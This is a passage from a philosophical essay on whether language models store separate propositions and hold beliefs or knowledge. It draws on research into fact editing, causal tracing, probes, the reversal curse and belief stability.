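
### Objections and replies

Some critics said that such networks were toys that could never learn even a few thousand propositions, or could not go beyond the propositions in their training. Ramsey and colleagues replied that Network A did generalise, since it gave the right answer for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training list. Their claim was also conditional, so it would survive even if the networks failed as models of memory. Language models have since shown that neural networks can learn far more than a few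 thousand propositions.

The philosopher Andy Clark objected that the weights are the wrong level at which to look for features that networks share. One of his examples was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Versions that started from different random weights ended up with different weights. But when researchers grouped each version's patterns of hidden activity by similarity, the groupings were much the same. Networks whose weights look nothing alike may therefore share something that generalisations about belief could describe.

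Ramsey and colleagues argue that the belief that dogs have fur is not the pattern of activity that the proposition produces in the hidden units, because the belief outlasts the pattern. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it today. A network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and it has the one for "dogs have fur" only while someone is feeding it that proposition.

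A disposition to produce the pattern would last, just as a dry sugar cube is still disposed to dissolve in water. Several critics proposed that beliefs are such dispositions. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the dispositions last, but deny that they can act separately, because the same weights underlie all of them. They see no sense in saying that Clouseau's disposition about the hotel was active on one occasion while his disposition about the train was not, and that the reverse was true on another.

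Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks that this reasoning has a gap. Ramsey and colleagues claim that no identifiable part of the network represents any one proposition, and infer that the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role in what the network does. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, and they give no argument for that. Egan compares the case to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that this gene causes the disease, even though its complicated chemical structure may not be a meaningful unit in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, from which one can delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

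Ramsey and colleagues had already conceded that networks might store propositions in a hidden way, much as a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Nobody looking at the memory could say where the sentence is, but someone who understood the system could erase it and leave the others intact. They had no argument that networks couldn't work like this, and they accepted that if anyone discovered such an encoding, their argument "would be seriously undermined". They insisted only that it was up to their critics to show that it was likely.

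Researchers have since looked for something like this in language models, mostly to correct outdated facts. Their results are relevant to the second premise and to whether the model itself has anything like separate beliefs. We can't learn from them whether people have beliefs, because a language model is not a theory of human memory.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

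Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter for a given fact. It involves running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its hidden states.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
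- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one hidden state back to its value from the clean run, then let the model carry on from there.

The importance of a hidden state is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. The feed-forward networks contributed most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues inferred that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers work like a lookup table, taking the subject's name as a "key" and returning facts about the subject as a "value".

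They then tried to change one entry in the table. Suppose that W is one of the weight matrices in a middle feed-forward network, and that it turns each key k into a value v, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they work out the key k\* that the model computes for "Space Needle", search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

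The numerator of Λ is the difference between the target value, v\*, and the value the matrix now gives for k\*. C summarises the keys that the matrix receives from ordinary text, and dividing by it steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The edit can alter every number in the matrix, yet it has almost no effect on a key that has little in common with the Space Needle's. With this method, called ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the required answer 99.8% of the time on a standard set of 10,000 edits.

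This looks a lot like the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist, since an editor can change one fact by making a small adjustment across a whole matrix. But it leaves open whether the original fact was in that matrix to begin with. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that editors normally change. The researchers then edited each fact at several different layers, and measured success as the share of the possible improvement that each edit achieved:

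rewrite score = (p(new answer) after − p(new answer) before) / (1 − p(new answer) before)

ROME scored 99% on average at its usual layer, the sixth, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Edits did not work best at the layers where tracing found the fact, though they should have if they worked by replacing a fact where it was stored. At layer 6 the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

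The researchers also tried a version of editing designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results then had some bearing on whether an edit succeeded, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than choosing a layer by tracing. So a successful edit may override the old fact from somewhere else instead of replacing it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which fits the finding that edits work nearly everywhere but doesn't support the idea that each fact has one place of its own.

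### Side effects of an edit

Common sense says that Henry can forget where the keys are and forget nothing else. The corresponding test for a model is to change one fact and see what else changes. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the result of an edit as

F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

where F is the set of facts the model had before, ΔF is the intended change, and R(ΔF) is everything else that changes with it. These ripple effects can reach other facts about the same subject. They can also reach apparently unrelated facts that happen to have similar hidden states.

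Some of the changes that ripple out from an edit are correct. If an editor moves Harold Tunks's birth from 1931 to 1941, the model should also make him ten years younger when he died, but it should leave other surveyors' birthdays alone. Even Henry loses more than one belief. Egan points out that a man who forgets he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something, and that nobody can ring him.

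It is often unclear what an edit should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) imagine telling a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. To get a clear standard for judging edits, the researchers trained a model on sentences generated from a database of facts, then compared its probabilities after an edit with those of an ideal reasoner who had seen the same data. The edits carried over poorly to related facts, which left the model's answers inconsistent.

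Attempts to remove knowledge from a model tend to damage other knowledge too. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a model with 8 billion weights unlearn dangerous biology. Their benchmark, *RippleBench*, used about 353,000 questions on topics at varying distances from the target. Removing virology might also make a model worse at answering questions about allergies. All eight methods did the most damage near the target and progressively less further away.

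However, when Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on three other models, the pattern of damage for each method was almost identical. They conclude that the damage to other knowledge comes from the method and not from the model. If so, facts may be easier to separate than these experiments suggest, and better methods would do less of this damage. But these methods try to remove a whole field of knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about how cleanly someone could remove a single fact, such as one person's birthday.

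### Several layers and a backup route

Tracing and editing are both ways of looking for the layers where a fact is stored. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, instead asked which layers a name has to pass through before the model can answer. They tested versions of LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3 with about 8 billion weights each, using 2,000 facts per model.

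One example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The researchers first froze the hidden state for "Angela Merkel" at successive layers to find the earliest layer after which the model could answer "German" without processing the name further. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then tested which of the layers before that point the name could skip, by giving the skipped layers the hidden states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were evidently not supplying the answer.

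For each fact, they ended up with a list of layers from which they could not remove any without losing the answer. The lists averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial conversion of the name into numbers as one step, so no single layer retrieves the fact. The lists skipped at least one layer for 78.6% of facts in Qwen but only 33.1% in LLaMA, so the word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen much better than LLaMA.

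They also let the search run past the point where the answer is normally ready. For 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, the search found a second list of layers that also produced the right answer. These backup routes were longer and went deeper into the model. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the start of one route to the end of the other. They found the backups only by interfering with the model, and they allow that an ordinary run may never use these routes, which could be leftovers from training.

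Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains why tracing is a poor guide to editing. If a name has to pass through several layers, an editor can change the answer at any step the name can't skip, wherever the fact itself is stored. Redundancy would also make facts hard to delete, because blocking one route may leave another open. The study does not show whether facts are separate from each other, because it measured which layers each fact needs, and two facts that need the same layers might still use them quite differently.

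A hidden state can also affect an answer without containing the fact. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked models which continent various countries are in, and separated the part of the hidden state that specifies the country from the part that carries the continent. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, reversing the country part changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. So when restoring a hidden state brings back the right answer, as in causal tracing, the state may only specify which fact later layers retrieve. A related test on Gemma and Llama models gave less uniform results.

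### Facts as terms in a sum

It may seem that if every weight helps to store every fact, the facts can't be separate. A very simple kind of memory shows that they can. A Hebbian memory (after the psychologist Donald Hebb) stores facts by adding up one term for each:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Here each k is a code for a subject and each v is the answer to store. Suppose a memory with two weights stores the birth months of Harold Tunks (March, or 3) and his sister Edna (May, or 5). If his code is (1, 1) and hers is (1, −1), the weights are 3 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (8, −2).

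To look up Tunks, we multiply each weight by the matching number in his code and add the results, which gives 8 − 2 = 6. We then divide by 2, the sum of the squares of the numbers in the code, to get 3, for March. For Edna, the same steps give 8 + 2 = 10 and then 5, for May. Both weights help to store both facts, and March can't be seen just by looking at the pair (8, −2).

Subtracting Edna's term, 5 × (1, −1), leaves the weights at (3, 3), which still give 3 for Tunks but give 0 for Edna. This removes her birth month and keeps his, although it changes every weight in the memory.

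The separation is perfect because the two codes are at right angles. If Edna's code were (1, 0), the weights would be (8, 3) and looking up Tunks would give 5.5, because part of her term would leak into his answer. Real models have far too many facts for all their codes to be at right angles, so we should expect some leakage.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that, under mild conditions, the kind of feed-forward network found in current language models is equivalent to a more elaborate memory of this sort, with one term for each stored example. But the rule for looking up any one fact depends on all the stored examples, so the terms are not independent.

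They also showed that they could swap one fact-storing network for another. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text about books and their authors, and stored the facts about who wrote what in a feed-forward network they had prepared separately. To edit the facts, they built a new network from the revised list and swapped it in without retraining the rest of the model. When they changed 10% of the facts, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines whether it gets the edited facts right, leaves the others unchanged and handles paraphrases. The best rival editing method scored 0.550.

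This result is impressive, but it separates the facts from the rest of the model more than from each other, since the researchers rebuild the whole store for every edit. The method also requires keeping the facts in one replaceable part from the start. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and the results of Hochman and colleagues suggest that ordinary training spreads the work over several layers.

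Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a rival account in which the numbers that represent a subject's name already contain the answers to many questions about it, added together, and the feed-forward network only picks out the answer that the question calls for. In small models trained on random facts, they rewrote the numbers for the names to encode a new set of facts and left the feed-forward network unchanged. That network then got many of the new facts right, so it can't have been a store of the old ones. They could also swap one answer about a subject while leaving the model's other answers about that subject largely alone.

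When the researchers made the models too small for the number of facts, 78–84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the right subject, as if a model had given Tunks's birthplace when asked for his job. We would expect such errors if the answers overlap. In five ordinary language models, the researchers could use a simple formula to read many facts about a subject from its hidden states, but they did not show that the models themselves use the information this way.

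Garcia and colleagues would place Tunks's birthday in a feed-forward network, and Ravfogel and colleagues would place it in the representation of his name. Real models may well store facts in both ways. Neither kind of small model gives each fact its own weights, but researchers could still change chosen facts in both kinds while leaving the others mostly unchanged. That result matters more for propositional modularity than where the facts are stored.

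### Whether knowledge needs a separate inner item

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to be able to read a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 80%. His long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of the system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record that the program has the goal of winning, that it gives an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and that it therefore has the goal of making that move.

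Existing methods are a long way from listing the facts stored in a model. Causal tracing works on one fact at a time, which someone has to choose in advance. It can also make an edit seem more successful than it is. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model will advise a tourist to fly to Rome to see it, but will not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Another method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts from the hidden states whether a proposition is true. Researchers have used probes to read the positions of the pieces from a network that plays Othello, but each proposition needs its own probe and many examples where the truth is already known. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into millions of features, don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they are better at finding concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge,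 than claims about them.

Chalmers distinguishes currently active beliefs, which in a neural network would be in the hidden states, from dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep and which in a network would be in the weights. He doesn't think a system needs sentences in its head, or an architecture built around beliefs, to have either kind. This is close to the proposal that Ramsey and colleagues rejected because dispositions in a network can't act separately.

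Their objection that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition played a part in a network's answer looks weaker now. When an editor changes where a model places the Eiffel Tower, the model's travel advice changes too, so the stored location evidently plays a part in the advice. Someone could use the same method to find out whether a model had concluded that the butler was lying from its information about the hotel or about the train. The answer might be hard to get if the model fell back on the train as soon as the editor removed the hotel, but a person like Clouseau might do the same.

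There is also good reason to doubt that each belief needs its own item. As Chalmers notes, someone who believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and no finite system could store all of these separately. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia also knows that it isn't the capital of Peru, but probably hadn't stored that fact before being asked. Network A gave the right answer for "Cats have legs" without having trained on it. So separate items could be necessary at most for a core of facts from which a system works out the rest.

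Even for the core, the requirement seems too strong. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that a woman's memories of Canberra and of Sydney involve exactly the same brain cells, with different patterns of connection strength across all of them. We would still say that she knows the capital of Australia, and we would treat the finding as a discovery about how brains store facts. This supports Egan's view that common sense commits us to claims about what beliefs do, but not about how they are built. The three conditions in the traditional analysis of knowledge don't include separate storage either.

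Chalmers counts even a thermostat as having attitudes in a broad sense, because it represents the temperature and has a goal for it. This sense is useful for engineers who want to avoid arguments about minds, but it is far too broad to tell us what a system knows. Whether a model believes what it states depends on how it behaves in a wide range of situations.

Knowledge does seem to require a weaker kind of separateness, in which the answer depends on something specific to the fact. The model that placed Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa was probably guessing from his first name. If so, its weights held only a general tendency and nothing specifically about where he died, so an editor could not have changed that answer without changing the model's answers about other people with Ethiopian names. By contrast, if a model has really learned Harold Tunks's birthday, an editor with good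 enough tools could change its answers about his birthday and age without changing its answers about other surveyors' birthdays.

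## Whether the model believes what it states

If someone asks a language model for a letter from a flat-earther, it will write that the Earth is flat, and nobody would take this to be the model's own view. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, it may make up a date. So when a model states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the statement alone doesn't show that the model believes it. On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, so it matters what else believing would take.

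### Three positions on belief

Many philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Robert Stalnaker's version, on which someone believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. For example, a tourist who wants to see Australia's parliament and believes that it sits in Canberra will buy a ticket to Canberra. Interpretationism, a related view, says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

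Neither view requires a belief to take a particular form inside the system. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out actions, could have beliefs under almost all the theories it considers. Some versions are more demanding because the dispositions they count include conscious reactions, such as feeling surprised to find the parliament somewhere else.

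Other philosophers think that a belief is an inner representation, something in the believer's head that stands for the world being a certain way and guides what the believer does. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think it plausible that language models have inner representations, but unclear whether any of these are beliefs. A representation need not be a belief in what people say, since a model could represent that many people make a claim without representing the claim as true.

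Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that models have no beliefs, because believing something means being in a mental state of taking it to be true, and machines have no mental states. They therefore consider it a category mistake to say that machines know things as people do. They add that models only pick up statistical patterns in text, and that human readers supply the meaning.

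The point about statistics is the weaker part of this argument. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) answer a similar claim, that a model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. They think this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things in the process. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

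That reply doesn't show that models have mental states, but Krzanowski and Lipińska mostly assume that models lack them rather than argue for it. If "mental state" implies consciousness, they may well be right, though we could still use "belief" in a thinner sense. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) borrows one from Daniel Dennett. Dennett says we could call a raccoon's inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief, but we would still use the same reasoning to predict what the raccoon does. This thin sense is enough for most of what people want to know about a model's factual beliefs, such as whether it will rely on Canberra being Australia's capital when it plans a trip.

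### What an inner belief would have to be like

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for an inner representation to count as belief-like. They mean a representation that marks sentences as true or false (or as more or less likely) and that the model uses to work out what to write. Researchers would try to read it with a probe.

The first condition is accuracy. The marks should mostly be correct on well-settled matters where the model ought to be right, so a probe should be able to distinguish "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from "Sydney is the capital of Australia". This isn't sufficient. One early probe was right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently detected some feature that correlated with truth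 in its training sentences.

Coherence requires the marks to fit together. If a model marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true, and it should mark the negation of each as false. Sentences with the same meaning should get the same mark. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 100%.

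Uniformity means that the same method of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and job applicants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against it, since the pattern that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative sentences about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that marked truth one way in geography and another way in arithmetic would still be tracking the truth, but researchers would find its beliefs harder to read.

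Finally, the model has to use its marks of truth. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the mark. Editing experiments come close to this test. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome will send tourists to Rome, but the edit changes the stored fact rather than a mark of its truth.

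All four conditions come in degrees, as they do for people, whose beliefs are never perfectly coherent.

### Predicting many answers from one number

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they expected to learn too little from behaviour. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offered models bets anyway, along with other kinds of question, and got surprisingly orderly results.

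They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments that might come out either way. For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions were bets that would win r points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, a gambler who cares only about the average result should accept when

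r × p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/(r + 1)

A bet that wins two points is therefore worth taking if the probability is above one third. Other prompts gave this threshold directly or specified that a missed case was r times as bad as a false alarm, which is equivalent.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers about a case with a single number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For the yes-or-no decisions, the formula is

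log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the exercise would be uninformative, because one number could encode any pattern of answers.

They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they put cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Weaker models also often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt called the decision a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so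 their stated confidence is a good guide to their decisions.

This is strong evidence for belief on an interpretationist view, though Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of it and still deny that models believe anything. The cases were also uncertain ones described in the prompt, not facts learned in training. In a further test of two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning it wrote out before answering. A model's beliefs about uncertain cases may therefore depend as much on the particular conversation as on the model. We would expect its confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital to vary much less in this way.

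### Five definitions of knowledge and a platypus

Even if a model has true beliefs, they are not necessarily knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked philosophers and computer scientists how much they agreed with a short version of each.

| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
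|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and people can at least partly see what justifies it | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | p is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
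| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction (J. L. Austin) | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Some of these adaptations are loose. The one based on Williamson's account doesn't require p to be true, although he holds that only truths can be known.

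Fierro and colleagues tested three of the definitions on Llama-3-8B, a small model for its time, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it answered "no" when asked whether mammals lay eggs. If platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, then platypuses aren't mammals, so the model failed the true-belief definition. It passed the definition based on useful prediction, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in nearly every case. It also passed the one based on justification, because it could explain step by step which features make a platypus a mammal.

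The definition without justification was, oddly, the hardest to satisfy, because it requires the model to believe everything that follows from p, which no person could do. To meet that requirement, anyone who accepts the basic rules of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including the ones nobody has proved yet. It is also doubtful that the model contradicted itself. A biology teacher might say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a rule with a few exceptions, and the model's own explanation included the fact that platypuses differ from most other mammals in this way. The test shows how much the result depends on the definition, but it is poor evidence that the model didn't believe that platypuses are mammals.

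The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Of the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Of the computer scientists, 31% said no, 34% said yes, and the rest were undecided or unable to give a clear answer. More people thought models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, so a large part of their resistance was specific to language models.

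These are opinions from 2024 or earlier about models that are now well out of date. The survey had only 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers, so the 11% who said yes were about six people. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, so the sample may not represent either profession.

### Answers that depend on the wording

A common reason for denying that models believe things is that their answers are inconsistent. The models that Hase, Kozareva and colleagues tested in 2021, which had about 100 million weights, gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question less than 70% of the time. Rewording alone made no significant difference to the newer models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

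Some of a model's apparent ignorance comes from how its answers are graded. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, point out that strict marking rejects "PSG" when the answer key has "Paris Saint-Germain". When they forced models to choose from a list of standard names, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. But the list contained only answers of the right kind, such as football clubs for a question about clubs, so some of the improvement may have come from ruling out bad guesses.

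A model may also answer a different question from the one the user meant. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models often said no when X was false. With "I vaguely remember", their accuracy was 50 points lower on false claims than on true ones, whereas with "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points higher. In many of their written reasoning steps, the models checked whether X was true. Instructing them not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar verbs. The experiment was about users' beliefs, not the models' own, but it shows that changing a verb can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to what the model believes about X.

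### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known example of patchy knowledge in language models is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 different wordings that always put the name first. The model could then often say who Daphne Barrington was. But when asked questions in the other direction, such as who directed "A Journey Through Time", it was right about 0% of the time and assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on facts that always put the description first produced the same failure in reverse.

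Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. The models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so they had no trouble with the logic. The likely cause is that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B from A but not for predicting A from B.

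*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every reversed question is a fair test. Harold Tunks was born on 9 March 1931, but so were many other people, and a model hasn't failed if it can't answer "Who was born on 9 March 1931?" with his name. "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" is a fair reversal because it has only one answer.

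The reversal curse is much weaker in newer models. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5's gap between the two directions shrinks from 9 points to 2 when it reasons before answering.

People have a milder version of the same problem. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have found that people generally recall lists less well in reverse. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case like the one they found in language models, where learning a fact in one direction gave no help at all in the other.

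### Facts that are stored but hard to produce

A model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, without reasoning first, Gemini-3-Pro recalled 63.3% of its encoded facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, compared with 84.6% from popular ones. Reasoning cut this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Even with reasoning, the best models failed to recall 11–12% of all the facts.

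These were simple facts, such as where Oasis played their first show, so the model had little to work out. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't produce immediately, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning seems mainly to help the model find facts it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue, which you can recall by thinking about related things.

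### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

G. E. Moore noticed that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing, yet would be absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. If models understood this connection between assertion and belief, we might take that as a sign that their own assertions express beliefs.

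Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences of this kind. The models generally judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than flat contradictions, as people do. Their judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. In one story, a pupil called Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and reasonably adds "but I don't believe that". When the models reasoned first, this setting raised their acceptance of the sentence by 53 points, compared with only 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

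Further tests suggested that the models weren't reaching their answers by thinking about Robin's beliefs. Zheng and colleagues asked each model which sentences it would say in various situations, and separately which situations a speaker of each sentence might be in. The two sets of answers didn't match, and reasoning made the mismatches more frequent. In their written reasoning, the models tended instead to apply a rule about the paradox, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of cases.

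This means that a model's correct verdict on Moore's sentence is no evidence that the model believes its own assertions. But none of this counts against the models having beliefs. A philosophy student with plenty of beliefs might reason in the same way if she had memorised the textbook answer.

### How firmly a model holds a belief

A model can be equally confident in two beliefs but hold one less securely. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

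They start from the Lockean thesis, according to which believing something means giving it a probability above some threshold t. Hannes Leitgeb's Humean thesis adds that the probability must stay above t when the believer supposes any other statement that she doesn't reject. Dies and colleagues turn this into a matter of degree:

stability of P = share of the other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which Pr(P | x) > t

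Pr(P | x) is the probability of P supposing that x is true. If there are 200 other statements x that a model doesn't reject, and Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for 176 of them, the model's belief in P has a stability of 0.88. Beliefs about where cities are typically had this stability across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Beliefs about medical treatments (0.71) and the meanings of words (0.74) were less stable.

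The researchers obtained these probabilities with probes, so Herrmann and Levinstein's warning applies: a probe may pick up something other than belief. The threshold could also be as low as one third, which is less confidence than most people would call believing. But the measure did predict behaviour. Among beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones shifted more when a user kept challenging them, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. (A later section deals with models that users argue out of true claims.)

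### Which failures count against belief

A system can be inconsistent and still have beliefs. As *How LLMs Might Think* puts it, bad inferences are still inferences. Failures count against a belief when they leave nothing steady enough to call one. A model has no belief about Harold Tunks's birthday if it gives a different date each time someone asks, or if the date changes when the question changes from "When was he born?" to "What is his date of birth?" It also has no such belief if it always recites the right date but never relies on it, for example if it works out his age from some other year.

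Most of the other failures show only that the model hasn't completely mastered a topic. Plenty of people who believe that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia couldn't produce the name if asked, but would recognise it. Many know that whales are mammals but couldn't say what makes something a mammal. We don't conclude that these people lack the beliefs, so we shouldn't conclude that a model lacks a belief because it needs to reason before it can recall a fact, or because it knows little about egg-laying mammals.

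The original reversal curse is a borderline case of belief. Someone who could tell us that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", but didn't recognize the title on its own, would seem to have memorized a sentence more than formed a belief about a film. An older model with that problem had at best a partial belief. In the newest models, the remaining gap of a few points between the two directions looks more like ordinary human forgetfulness.

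By these standards, today's best models believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, at least in the dispositionalist and interpretationist sense. It is still an open question whether they have a single internal marker of truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition would require. A model could believe in the same sense that Tunks was born on 9 March 1931. It would have to give that date however the question was worded and use it to work out his age, but it wouldn't need to name him when given the date.

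## Whether a belief stays justified when its evidence is lost

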